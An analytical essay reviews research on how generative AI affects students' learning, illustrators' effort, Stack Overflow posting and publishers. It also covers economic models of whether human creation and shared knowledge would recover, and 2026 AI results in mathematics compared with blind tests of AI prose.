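
The largest longer-term study of learning is also the most alarming. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for up to two and a half years. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished each assignment about 30% faster. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20% relative to students who never used AI. Scores fell by 24% in high school entrance exams and by 18% in university entrance exams, but the full effect took about two years to appear.

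About four-fifths of the AI users finished homework so quickly, and with such good scores, that they were probably having AI do it. This group accounts for most of the losses. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same as them in exams.

A fall of 20% is very large for an educational study, and AI may not explain all of it. Students chose when to start using AI, and one who is losing interest in school or has just got a new phone may start using it just as his grades begin to fall. The study's difference-in-differences comparison can't separate such changes from the effect of AI. The students also reported their own starting dates, after teachers told them to check when they had registered.

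Fan describes similar results from a learning website that recorded 3.2 million student interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that a chatbot could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The most likely explanation is that some students were using AI instead of learning.

Schools and students seem to be adapting. In the Chinese study, the estimated loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, even as the chatbots improved. Schoolchildren are also an imperfect guide to future artists and programmers, because people who take up drawing or coding usually want to be good at it, while a teenager who dislikes geography has good reason to let AI do his homework. However, a junior designer who wants the skill may still hand the task to AI when a deadline is close.

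### AI as a tutor

Good tutors are expensive, and AI could provide one to millions of people who would otherwise have no help. Some tools designed for teaching have worked well. Strömberg and colleagues cite a trial at Harvard in which first-year physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Fan describes another trial, with 968 participants, in which people practised responding with empathy and got feedback from AI. They improved by almost one standard deviation, enough to move an average person ahead of about five-sixths of the others.

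AI may also be able to teach manual skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of research on simulated surgery, combined four studies with 268 participants and found that trainees did slightly better with AI tutoring than with a human expert. The reviewers consider the evidence weak, and the trainees reported more mental strain with AI. Still, an AI tutor that only matched an expert would be valuable, especially in countries with few surgeons to spare for teaching.

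In all three cases the learners did the work themselves and the AI taught or corrected them. The trials show that AI can teach, but not that people will choose to learn from it when they could have the finished product instead. With an AI tutor, a young illustrator may learn faster than her teachers did, but she still needs to earn a living during the years it takes to become good.

### Why illustrators stopped sooner

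AI can change how hard people try, even when they are already skilled. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student illustrators to draw two scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. For the second, 168 could use an image generator, while the other 51 worked without AI both times. The researchers recorded the work in progress, and experts rated how each picture looked at 15-minute intervals without knowing who had used AI.

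With AI, the pictures reached an average of 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. Further work with AI brought no measurable improvement after about an hour, while pictures made without AI kept getting better for about two hours. Among people who used the full 150 minutes, quality was about the same with or without AI.

Access to AI cut the time the illustrators spent by 24 minutes on average, and 77% of those who used it finished their second picture sooner than their first. Many stopped at around 60 minutes, even though the best picture would win 10,000 yuan. Average quality rose slightly, but the difference could be due to chance.

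Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of illustrators produced a worse picture with AI than without it, mostly after spending less time on it. The figure doesn't show that AI harmed the work of a third of them, because two pictures by the same person usually differ in quality. If AI had made no difference, roughly half of the illustrators would have scored lower the second time.

The finding about effort is stronger and bears more directly on stagnation. If artists solve the hardest problems in the last hour of work, someone who always stops after the first hour gets less practice at solving them. The experiment can't test this, because it covered a single picture with AI and didn't measure whether anyone's drawing got better or worse.

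The study does suggest that AI reduces the reward for drawing skill. In the group without AI, illustrators who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43. Among AI users the correlation was only 0.13. This might reasonably discourage someone deciding whether to spend ten years learning to draw. But having good ideas may matter more once software does most of the drawing, so artists might put their effort into that skill instead. The image generator in the study dates from 2024, and newer tools that let artists control details could make the later hours of practice worthwhile again.

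### Questions that programmers no longer post

People also learn skills from what strangers write down. When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, the answer stays online for anyone who later has the same problem, whereas only she sees the answer a chatbot gives her.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of the decline since then. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated AI's share by comparing the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful. It found a 25% fall relative to these sites. The true effect could be larger, because some people on the comparison sites will have switched to ChatGPT too.

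The site seems to have lost some questions worth keeping. If all the lost questions had been duplicates, the remaining posts should have become better on average, and experienced users should have kept posting. Instead, users' votes on posts didn't change significantly, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. Votes are, however, a crude measure of how useful a post will be in five years.

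The loss matters most for new problems. A chatbot can explain an old error because thousands of people have written about it, but somebody has to work out how to fix a fault that appeared last week. If they solve it in a private chat, the next person has to start again. Economists have modelled how this could deplete public knowledge as a whole. AI agents can now solve many new problems by reading the code and testing it, so programmers may need each other's posts less than they did in 2023. AI firms may also learn from their users' conversations, but then the knowledge belongs to a company instead of being free for everyone to read.

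### Open-source projects and publishers

Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, depends on people who write code in public and help others do the same. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that generative AI is associated with higher output from programmers on GitHub. It also describes a study of 187,489 developers in which access to Copilot led them to spend more time coding and less time managing projects.

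More code is good for everyone who uses it. But managing an open-source project includes checking newcomers' contributions and telling them what to fix, which is how many programmers learn to write code that others can rely on. Newcomers may learn less if people have cut back on this feedback, though nothing of value is lost if they have only cut back on paperwork. The figures in the review don't separate feedback from paperwork.

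Publishers face a more direct threat, because many of them earn money each time someone visits their site. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google search pages with an AI summary at the top, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries probably caused only part of this gap, since they tend to appear for simple questions, where people might not have clicked on a result anyway.

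A site that loses half its visitors from search may lose much of its advertising income and have less money to pay for articles. If publishers cut back as a result, that would be crowding out, but click counts don't measure whether they have. It also matters which articles disappear. Losing one of many similar pages on how to boil an egg would do little harm, but the same advertising may have paid for original reporting.

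### What chess and Go players learned from machines

People did not give up chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and players now train with programs that no human can beat. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a stronger program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals played markedly better moves after AlphaGo's win. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

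This is strong evidence against the idea that people stop developing a skill once machines surpass them. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings the programs recommend, but memorising good moves is part of learning Go. AI also increased novelty here, whereas in many writing experiments it made people's work more alike.

Go has advantages that most creative work lacks. Players must choose every move in a tournament themselves, so letting a machine do their practice would be self-defeating. A Go program can also calculate exactly how much a bad move hurt a player's position, and no such calculation exists for a dull paragraph in a novel. Still, chess training suggests that even players can misuse the help. Learners don't always know when help will teach them something, so a 12-week trial mentioned by Contractor and Reyes compared tips on demand with tips that the software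 gave only at key moments.

The biggest difference between chess and most creative work is that audiences want to watch people play chess. Sponsors still support grandmasters even though computers play better, so a talented child can still hope to make a living from the game. A publisher that needs a book cover, however, may be happy with one made by a machine. Chess and Go show that people will keep learning from machines that outperform them, at least where someone still rewards human skill.

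## Would a decline in human creation correct itself?

If people stop creating and AI gets worse as a result, creating should become worthwhile again, so some human creation would probably survive. But it could remain well below its old level, or fail to recover at all if buyers can't recognise human work or AI does well enough without it. The arguments for and against recovery rest on mathematical models that nobody has fitted to data on creators, so the models are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to recovery or collapse.

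### Why some people would keep creating

Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, argues that AI will never replace every creator. Li takes the argument from a 1980 paper on the stock market by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If share prices already reflected all information about companies, no investor would pay for research. But without research, prices would stop reflecting new information, and research would become profitable again. Some investors therefore keep doing research while others follow the market.

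Creative work could behave in the same way. If AI gave people everything they wanted at almost no cost, nobody would bother to create. AI would then have only old material to learn from and would go out of date, so creating would become worthwhile again.

In Li's model, each person either creates what they need or gets it from AI. Creating brings a benefit R at a cost C. Using AI has a lower cost, c, and brings a benefit r that grows with λ, the share of people who create. AI is worthless if nobody creates and almost as good as human work if everyone does. People switch to whichever option leaves them better off, so the shares settle where both options have the same net benefit, R − C = r − c.

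For example, suppose R is 10, C is 4, c is 1 and r is 10√λ. Creators net R − C, which is 6. AI users net r − c, which is also 6 when λ is 0.49. If more than 49% of people created, AI would be good enough that some of them would switch to it, and if fewer did, AI would be poor enough that some users would go back to creating. The decline corrects itself, but only about half of people still create, whereas everyone would without AI.

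Now suppose that the cost of using AI falls from 1 to 0.1. The share who create falls to 37%, and everyone still nets 6. AI gets worse until it is no better than creating for oneself, which wipes out the whole saving. (Li's text says that the share of creators falls as the cost of AI rises, but the paper's own equation gives the opposite.)

People could do better than 6. Too few people create because each creator improves AI for everyone else and gets nothing for it. The table compares the share of people who end up creating with the share that would give people the highest average benefit.

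| Cost of using AI | Share who create | Average net benefit | Best share | Average at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 6 | 73% | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6 | 66% | 6.7 |

Cheaper AI could therefore make people better off, but only if something kept about two-thirds of them creating. That many wouldn't create on their own, because when two-thirds of people are creating, AI users get a larger net benefit than creators.

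The claim that some people will always create depends on the extreme assumption that AI is worthless without new human work. AI could still draw on old books if people stopped writing new ones. If AI provided a benefit of 5 from old material alone, rising to 10 when everyone creates (r = 5 + 5√λ), only 16% of people would create. If it provided more than 7 from old material alone, using AI would beat creating even with no creators left, and λ would fall to zero. Li concedes that the conclusion may not hold if AI can learn directly from the physical world.

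People in this model also create only for their own use and sell nothing, so there is no price that could rise when human work becomes scarce. An illustrator who has lost her commissions may still enjoy making pictures for herself, but they bring her no income. The model is therefore better evidence that people would keep making some new work than that anyone could earn a living from it.

### When coexistence helps and when it hurts

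*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reaches a similar result from Rogers' paradox, a 1988 finding about cultural evolution. Copying other people takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads. But copied information goes out of date, so copying spreads only until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves. At that point the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

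Suppose a right answer is worth 1, finding it takes effort worth 0.3, and 5% of facts change between one AI release and the next. In Le's model, AI ends up giving the right answer 70% of the time, so its users average 0.7, the same as people who find things out for themselves. About 12% of people have to keep finding things out for themselves if people write all of the text that AI learns from, and about 18% if AI writes 30% of it.

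The conclusion that nobody gains depends on everyone having the same costs. When Le spread the cost of finding out evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff was 0.84 with AI and 0.70 without it. The gains went to the people with the highest costs. Similarly, an image generator is worth more to someone who can't draw than to someone who draws easily. If people in Li's model differed in this way, cheaper AI would benefit some of them too.

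The average payoff also rises, to about 0.93, if users can check answers at a loss of 0.05 per check and find out for themselves when an answer is wrong. But checking works much better for a fact about tax law than for a poem, which has no correct version to check it against.

Other assumptions make coexistence harmful. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a model in which people work in pairs and share the benefit of what they make. Using AI takes less effort, but as more people use it, model collapse lowers the quality of what it produces.

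With one set of the paper's numbers, a person's own work is worth 4.5 and takes 2 in effort, so everyone nets 2.5 without AI. AI work takes only 1.5 in effort, but it would be worth 2 less than human work if everyone used AI. Eventually half of people use AI, and AI work is then worth 3.5. Someone who switches to AI at that point saves 0.5 in effort and lowers the value of the joint work by 1, but their partner bears half of that loss. The person who switches is therefore no worse off, but with half of people using AI, the average net benefit falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

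If AI work loses only 0.4 in value when everyone uses AI, then everyone does use it and nets 2.6, slightly more than before. If it loses 0.8, everyone still uses AI but nets 2.2, less than before. Human work survives only if widespread use makes AI work lose a lot of its value, and people can end up worse off whether or not human work survives.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that a stable mixture of human and AI work is "not evidence of healthy complementarity". This warning is useful but too broad as a general rule, because they assume everyone has the same costs. In Le's version, where costs vary, a stable mixture leaves many people better off.

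### Why an AI firm would underpay original creators most

Making AI firms pay creators for work that improves AI may be only a partial remedy. In the model by Dai and colleagues, a single dominant firm still pays too little, especially for the most original work.

Suppose an essayist writes things that nobody else would, so each hour of her work is worth $100 to an AI firm. She will work one hour a week for every $10 in her hourly rate. At $100 an hour she would work ten hours, which is the best amount for her and the firm combined, but the firm would make no profit. At $50 she works five hours and the firm makes $50 on each hour, for a weekly profit of $250. The firm can't make more at any other rate, so it pays her half of what her work is worth and gets half the ideal number of hours.

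When a large group of writers all follow the same trend, each repeats much of what the others have written, so each would do little work even under the ideal arrangement. The firm also has less reason to cut back on their work, because it learns most of what the whole group has to offer from the little it buys. In the paper's extreme case, with a vast number of similar creators, each does about 79% of the ideal amount, compared with 50% for the most original creators.

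This "originality penalty" means that original creators' pay falls further below the level that would bring out their best work than imitators' pay does. The firm may well still pay original creators more than imitators.

The result depends heavily on the firm being the only buyer. If several AI firms competed for the essayist, they would bid her rate up towards $100. Creators in this part of the model also have no other income or reason to work, so they produce nothing if the AI firm pays nothing. Most illustrators on Pixiv had little or no income there and kept posting after AI images arrived, so creation probably depends less on payments from AI firms than it does in the model.

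### How good AI could spoil its own training data

Dai and colleagues then ask what happens over time, when the firm has to keep buying new work because old material goes out of date. Some creators rely on their own ideas, but imitators rely more on AI as it improves. The imitators' work becomes more similar, so the firm learns less from each new piece.

In this model, a shortage of original work doesn't raise its price and bring original creators back, as it normally would, because the firm buys in bulk and pays everyone the same rate. Suppose three imitators sell their work for every original creator, and the imitators' work has become almost worthless. The average piece is then worth about a quarter as much as an original one, so the firm will pay at most about a quarter of what original work is worth. Raising the rate would attract imitators faster than original creators, so the firm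 has little reason to raise it.

If the original creators leave for better opportunities, the firm can't replace them by buying more imitative work. Imitative works share a bias that doesn't average out as more are added, just as a thousand film critics with the same prejudice are still prejudiced on average. The AI's accuracy therefore stays below a ceiling however much material the firm buys, and the imitators' reliance on AI lowers that ceiling. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision".

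The name makes the result sound more certain than it is. The calculation of the ceiling assumes that all the original creators have left. Whether they would leave depends on what they could earn elsewhere, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that the firm cares only about immediate profit. A firm that expected to still be training AI in ten years would have a reason to keep its best sources in business.

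The most important assumption is that the firm pays all creators the same rate. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators need not leave if the firm can pay them separately. AI firms can do this at least for well-known sources, as OpenAI did in its 2023 deal with the Associated Press. It is harder to do for a writer whose originality nobody has noticed yet. As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for creators as a group.

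### How better advice could erode shared knowledge

AI could also weaken culture and skilled fields by removing people's reasons to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient.

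People usually learn general and context-specific knowledge together, but mainly want the context-specific part. A programmer investigates a rare fault to get her own system running, and any answer she posts on Stack Overflow is a by-product. If AI fixes the fault for her, she has little reason to investigate and nothing new to post.

General knowledge also goes out of date, so people have to keep adding to it. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock by how precisely it describes the world. If change in the world adds 0.05 to the uncertainty each period, the stock follows this rule:

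next stock = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (current stock + new learning) + 0.05]

If the stock of general knowledge is 4 and people's learning adds 1, the stock rises to 5 before change reduces it to 4 again. If learning falls to 0.5 and stays there, the stock drops to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles near 2.9. But learning can keep falling, because general knowledge makes specific knowledge more useful, so people with less general knowledge have less reason to learn.

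General knowledge can fall to zero only if people react strongly to weaker incentives. The elasticity of effort must be above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts learning by more than 4%. With an elasticity of 5, a 10% fall in the reward cuts learning by about 41%. With an elasticity of 2, the same fall cuts learning by 19%, and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks but settles above zero.

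Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity for any real group. On Pixiv, illustrators' new bookmarks fell by about 30% and their uploads by 10%. If bookmarks are the reward, that implies an elasticity of about 0.3, far below 4. The comparison is rough, because the data cover six months of posting rather than years of learning, and people draw for more than bookmarks.

When the elasticity is above 4, a community keeps learning and maintains its general knowledge only if it starts with more than a threshold amount. Otherwise, it gradually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the threshold. Beyond a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough, so a small improvement in AI could cause a community with a healthy level of knowledge to eventually lose it all.

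Better AI can make people worse off even without a tipping point. Moving from poor to decent advice helps a lot, but moving from excellent to perfect advice helps very little. Each further loss of general knowledge, however, hurts more because less of it is left. In the model, long-run welfare therefore falls once AI becomes accurate enough.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot", but it may be uncomfortably close to the level that causes complete collapse. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the formulas put the best accuracy at more than 80% of that level.

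These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions that AI gives people advice about their own situation but adds no general knowledge, and that this advice is useless to a community without general knowledge. Real chatbots explain general medicine as well as comment on a patient's symptoms, so Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a version in which AI pools people's knowledge more effectively. The main result held unless the pooling improved very quickly as AI got better.

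In another version, AI produces some general knowledge without people. The stock then no longer falls to zero, but it still shrinks as AI's personal advice improves. How far it could fall therefore depends largely on how much new knowledge AI can produce by itself.

### Would teachers and enthusiasts keep knowledge alive?

Everyone in the Acemoglu model is identical and lives for only one period. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people most likely to prevent a collapse. Real societies have overlapping generations, and some older experts spend their time teaching, correcting mistakes and preserving what they know. Robbins calls them grandmothers, after anthropological research on how women past childbearing age support younger relatives. They aren't learning in order to solve a problem of their own, so AI that solves such problems doesn't remove their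 reason to contribute.

A small group of such people could preserve a disproportionate share of the knowledge. In the numerical example, learning of 1 sustained a stock of 4. If everyone else stopped learning and this group still contributed 0.1, the stock would settle at about 1.4. A tenth of the learning would preserve about a third of the knowledge, because a small stock loses a smaller share to change than a large one does. The remaining knowledge would also give other people some reason to learn again.

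Robbins is therefore right that adding even a few such people prevents the collapse to zero. But the objection assumes that there will always be such people. They became experts by spending decades in their fields, often starting in the junior jobs that employers are now cutting. Teachers and retired professionals might protect a field for a generation, but they can protect it for longer only if they find people to succeed them.

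Formal training can have a similar effect. Acemoglu and colleagues note that medicine requires a minimum number of years of study, which makes doctors' learning less sensitive to what AI offers. Novelists and illustrators have no such requirement, though many keep practising because they enjoy it.

Kallel's reply, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), separates what the original model shows from what popular summaries claim, and stresses that catastrophe is not guaranteed. Kallel recommends pooling verified human knowledge more effectively, which also raises welfare in the original model.

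In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer accepts the mechanism but thinks the danger is greater than the model suggests. Finance, marketing and online platforms make money by predicting what particular people will do, while few businesses earn much from checking claims or adding to common knowledge. This is a plausible reason markets might not repair the damage, but Fetzer offers no measurements.

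### When buyers can't tell what is scarce

In Cao's model, human work can become scarce without its price rising, because buyers don't check what they are getting. Suppose again that a specialist's article is worth $100 and an imitation $60. There are 100 specialists and 100 imitators. Each specialist needs a minimum price per article to carry on, and these minimums are spread evenly between $65 and $95.

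| Round | Specialists working | Price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $80 |
| 2 | 50 | $73 |
| 3 | 28 | $69 |
| 4 | 12 | $64 |
| 5 | 0 | $60 |

At $80, half of the specialists can't cover their costs, and each round of departures lowers the price for the rest. Buyers also have less reason to check as specialists leave, because they are less likely to find one. Once all the specialists have left, a new one would still get only about $60, so the market wouldn't recover on its own.

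The outcome changes if a few people ignore the price, as with Robbins's grandmothers. If 20 of the 100 specialists would keep writing whatever they were paid, the decline stops with about 33 still working, because those 20 keep the average quality high enough for another 13 to make a living. Cao accepts that intrinsic motivation, reputation, subsidies or licensing could sustain some skilled work.

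Reputation probably matters most in the arts, where a novelist with loyal readers needn't accept the average price. The model is therefore more convincing for newcomers and anonymous work, such as product descriptions and stock images, than for established authors.

There is evidence that checking can break down. Cao cites a review of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, by GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software. GPTZero found that at least 50 of the papers contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. In law, by contrast, courts penalise lawyers who file invented citations, and lawyers now check AI-written documents more carefully. Neither case shows that careful researchers or lawyers have given up because checking failed, so these cases support only the start of the spiral.

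Human work might instead survive as a luxury, as handwoven cloth did after the power loom. Cao replies that machine-made cloth never affected how looms were designed, whereas writing and research influence later work and train new AI. A small market for human novels could therefore preserve the craft while contributing much less to the rest of culture.

### How quickly could creators return?

In all four main models, by Li, Dai, Acemoglu, Cao and their colleagues, people can start creating or learning as soon as the reward is high enough, but real creators need years of practice. This delay matters because AI doesn't get worse as soon as people stop creating. It can keep using what they made earlier, so too many creators may leave before anyone notices a problem.

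In the example based on Li's model, AI is worth almost 10 when everyone creates. Using it then gives a net payoff of nearly 9, compared with 6 for creating. If AI stays that good for five years after people begin to leave, far more than half of creators could quit in that time. When AI falls behind, those who left recently can return fairly easily, but making up for the people who never learned the craft could take another decade. Li's equation shows where the balance lies, but it doesn't show how long reaching it would take or what people would lose on the way.

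Whether human creation recovers therefore depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption about | Human creation recovers if | It keeps falling if |
|---|---|---|
| AI without new human work | AI soon becomes much less useful | AI stays good enough that creating isn't worth the effort, though culture might still develop |
| Recognising human work | Buyers can check it cheaply or follow creators they trust | Buyers pay the same for originals and imitations |
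| Payment for improving AI | Creators receive much of the value they add | AI firms take the work for free, or one dominant firm sets the price |
| Response to lower rewards | People cut back a little | Small losses make many people stop creating or learning |
| People who ignore the rewards | Enough of them keep creating and teaching | They retire and nobody replaces them |
| Time needed to return | Skilled people are still available when demand recovers | The skills have gone and take years to rebuild |

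## Can AI produce new culture by itself?

AI can produce new ideas that experts value, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a result is right. The assumption that AI can only recombine existing work is therefore false of AI in general. It may still hold for novels and songs, because the only test of a new style is whether people come to value it. In blind tests, general readers already rate AI prose highly, while readers with literary training usually prefer the human version.

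### The case that AI can only rework the past

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them, such as a child's discovery that water can take any shape, from ideas that nobody has had before. During the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, Shackell, of Queensland University of Technology, argued that AI's creativity is neither kind. Shackell called it "generic" because a model works from statistical patterns in existing data and has no contact with the world those data describe.

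The argument is strongest for art that draws on experience. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may notice something that no book mentions, and a model trained only on books has no way to learn it.

Training also makes chatbots favour safe choices. Once a model can predict text, developers ask people to rate its answers and adjust it to produce more of the kind people rate highly. Suppose ten people score two poems out of 10. Three love the first and give it 10, but the other seven give it 3, so it averages 5.1. All ten find the second pleasant and give it 6. Training that rewards the higher average favours the second poem, even though somebody might remember the first for years.

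None of this proves that a model can't produce anything new. People learn from earlier work too, and a combination can be new even if every part of it is old. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which can lead a model to methods that appear nowhere in its training examples. Mathematics is a good place to look for them, because experts know which problems are unsolved.

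### New mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid, a typical point has four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and 36 at distance 65. Shrinking the grid so that 65 becomes the new unit therefore gives many more pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, and that the maximum number of pairs grows like n raised to a power that approaches 1.

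The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the excess is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

Much of the method was already in the literature. The points of a square grid correspond to a number system called the Gaussian integers, and the model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger systems. Mathematicians had built infinite sequences of such systems for other purposes and done similar counting within a single system. The new step was to use larger and larger systems as the number of points grew.

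Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, thinks people missed this because few would spend long trying to disprove something Erdős believed, and fewer still would also know the right number theory. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to rediscover it. He guessed that this one needed fairly few, but said he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

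Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* concluded that groundbreaking ideas were still beyond language models. A later experiment in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives this view some support. A system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, reached the same central idea as OpenAI's system in a 22-page draft, so the idea was probably within reach of existing knowledge. But Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so independent discovery doesn't rule out a groundbreaking idea.

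Bigger results followed in October, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which had guided research in computer science since 1999. It concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method. Both models found methods whose exponent grows more slowly. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core of the method with "no human input".

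Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs of the result. He also notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Hundreds of published results had assumed the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new methods do not refute, can replace it in the usual kind of argument. Here AI gave researchers new work to do, which is the opposite of developmental stagnation, at least for now.

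In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern, had been open for 167 years. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and worked out where they might apply. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

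The proof builds on an older argument by Stepanov, which relies on a polynomial being zero several times over at one point, as x² is at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude suggested a new step, which imitates the effect by repeating a known operation in a very long chain, with about 1,000 links for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and so has an interest in praising it, but the proof can be checked without relying on anyone's word.

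Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6. AI-made mathematics therefore helped lead to new mathematics within six weeks. By contrast, models that learn from each other's pictures or text tend to lose variety.

### What is left of the recombination assumption

These proofs are new to history by Boden's definition, so the assumption that AI adds nothing new is false, even if AI only reworks what people have made.

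The first claim is harder to dismiss. Before the full Riemann hypothesis was settled, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but it instead relied on previously unnoticed links between existing ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alexander Dunn, who calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Someone could say the same of Claude's chain of known operations. But if recombination can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, being limited to it does not restrict AI much.

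*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a direct test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. An AI would have to prove the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep statement that mathematicians proved decades ago, using only its elementary definition and no outside data or theory. Success would show that AI can build the necessary concepts for itself, but failure would be less informative, because human mathematicians have always relied on other people's theories too.

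It is also unclear how often AI can do this. In comments quoted by The Decoder, Bloom pointed out that AI companies work on many problems at once and report only their successes. He expected AI to solve problems that need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief", and thought these were probably a small proportion of the total. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that proportion look larger.

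### Why it is easier to check a proof than a poem

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checking programs.

When a computer can check AI's attempts automatically, AI can succeed even if most of them are bad. If one attempt in 100,000 works, the computer can discard the rest. But if a model writes one great poem in every 100,000, a person has to find it, and at five minutes a poem that would take one reader about four years of full-time work. The reader might also be wrong, since critics have dismissed many works that later generations admired.

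The same difference affects training. A model that practises on mathematics gets a reliable signal whenever it is right. For a poem, the nearest equivalent is people's ratings, which favour work that most raters find pleasant. Firms could train on sales or streaming figures instead, but those measure what is popular now, and a new style often begins with a small audience. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will produce a new kind of novel, though they do undermine the argument that it can't because it learned from old novels.

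Even in mathematics, a checker establishes only that a result is true. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version of the proof. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but most don't yet know why. Bloom judges an AI proof by whether it has taught people something about the problem. For the Erdős conjecture, his answer was a "moderated yes", because the proof revealed a use for number theory but gave geometers no powerful new tools.

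People also chose the problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's review of AI's role in discovery, stresses that every result in its table of achievements began with mathematicians who cared about the question. Culture depends on such choices as much as on solving problems, because somebody has to decide that a subject is worth a song. But Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too.

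### Blind comparisons of AI and human prose

If the audience decides what is good, one way to test AI writing is to have readers judge it without knowing who wrote it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports such a test, which compared AI models with expert writers. The judges were 28 people with postgraduate training in writing and 516 general readers with a college education. They compared pairs of excerpts and made 10,920 judgements about which was better written or closer to a given author's style.

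When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The reported six- to eight-fold preference is a ratio of odds, which makes the choices sound more lopsided than they were. Trained readers probably picked the human excerpt a little over 70% of the time. General readers saw no clear difference in style but preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

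The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained readers scored 0.41 for writing quality and general readers scored 0.08. Two general readers would agree on the better excerpt only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This supports the view that literary quality has no independent test, though it also suggests that training teaches people to look for the same things, which could be real merits or just the tastes of writing programmes.

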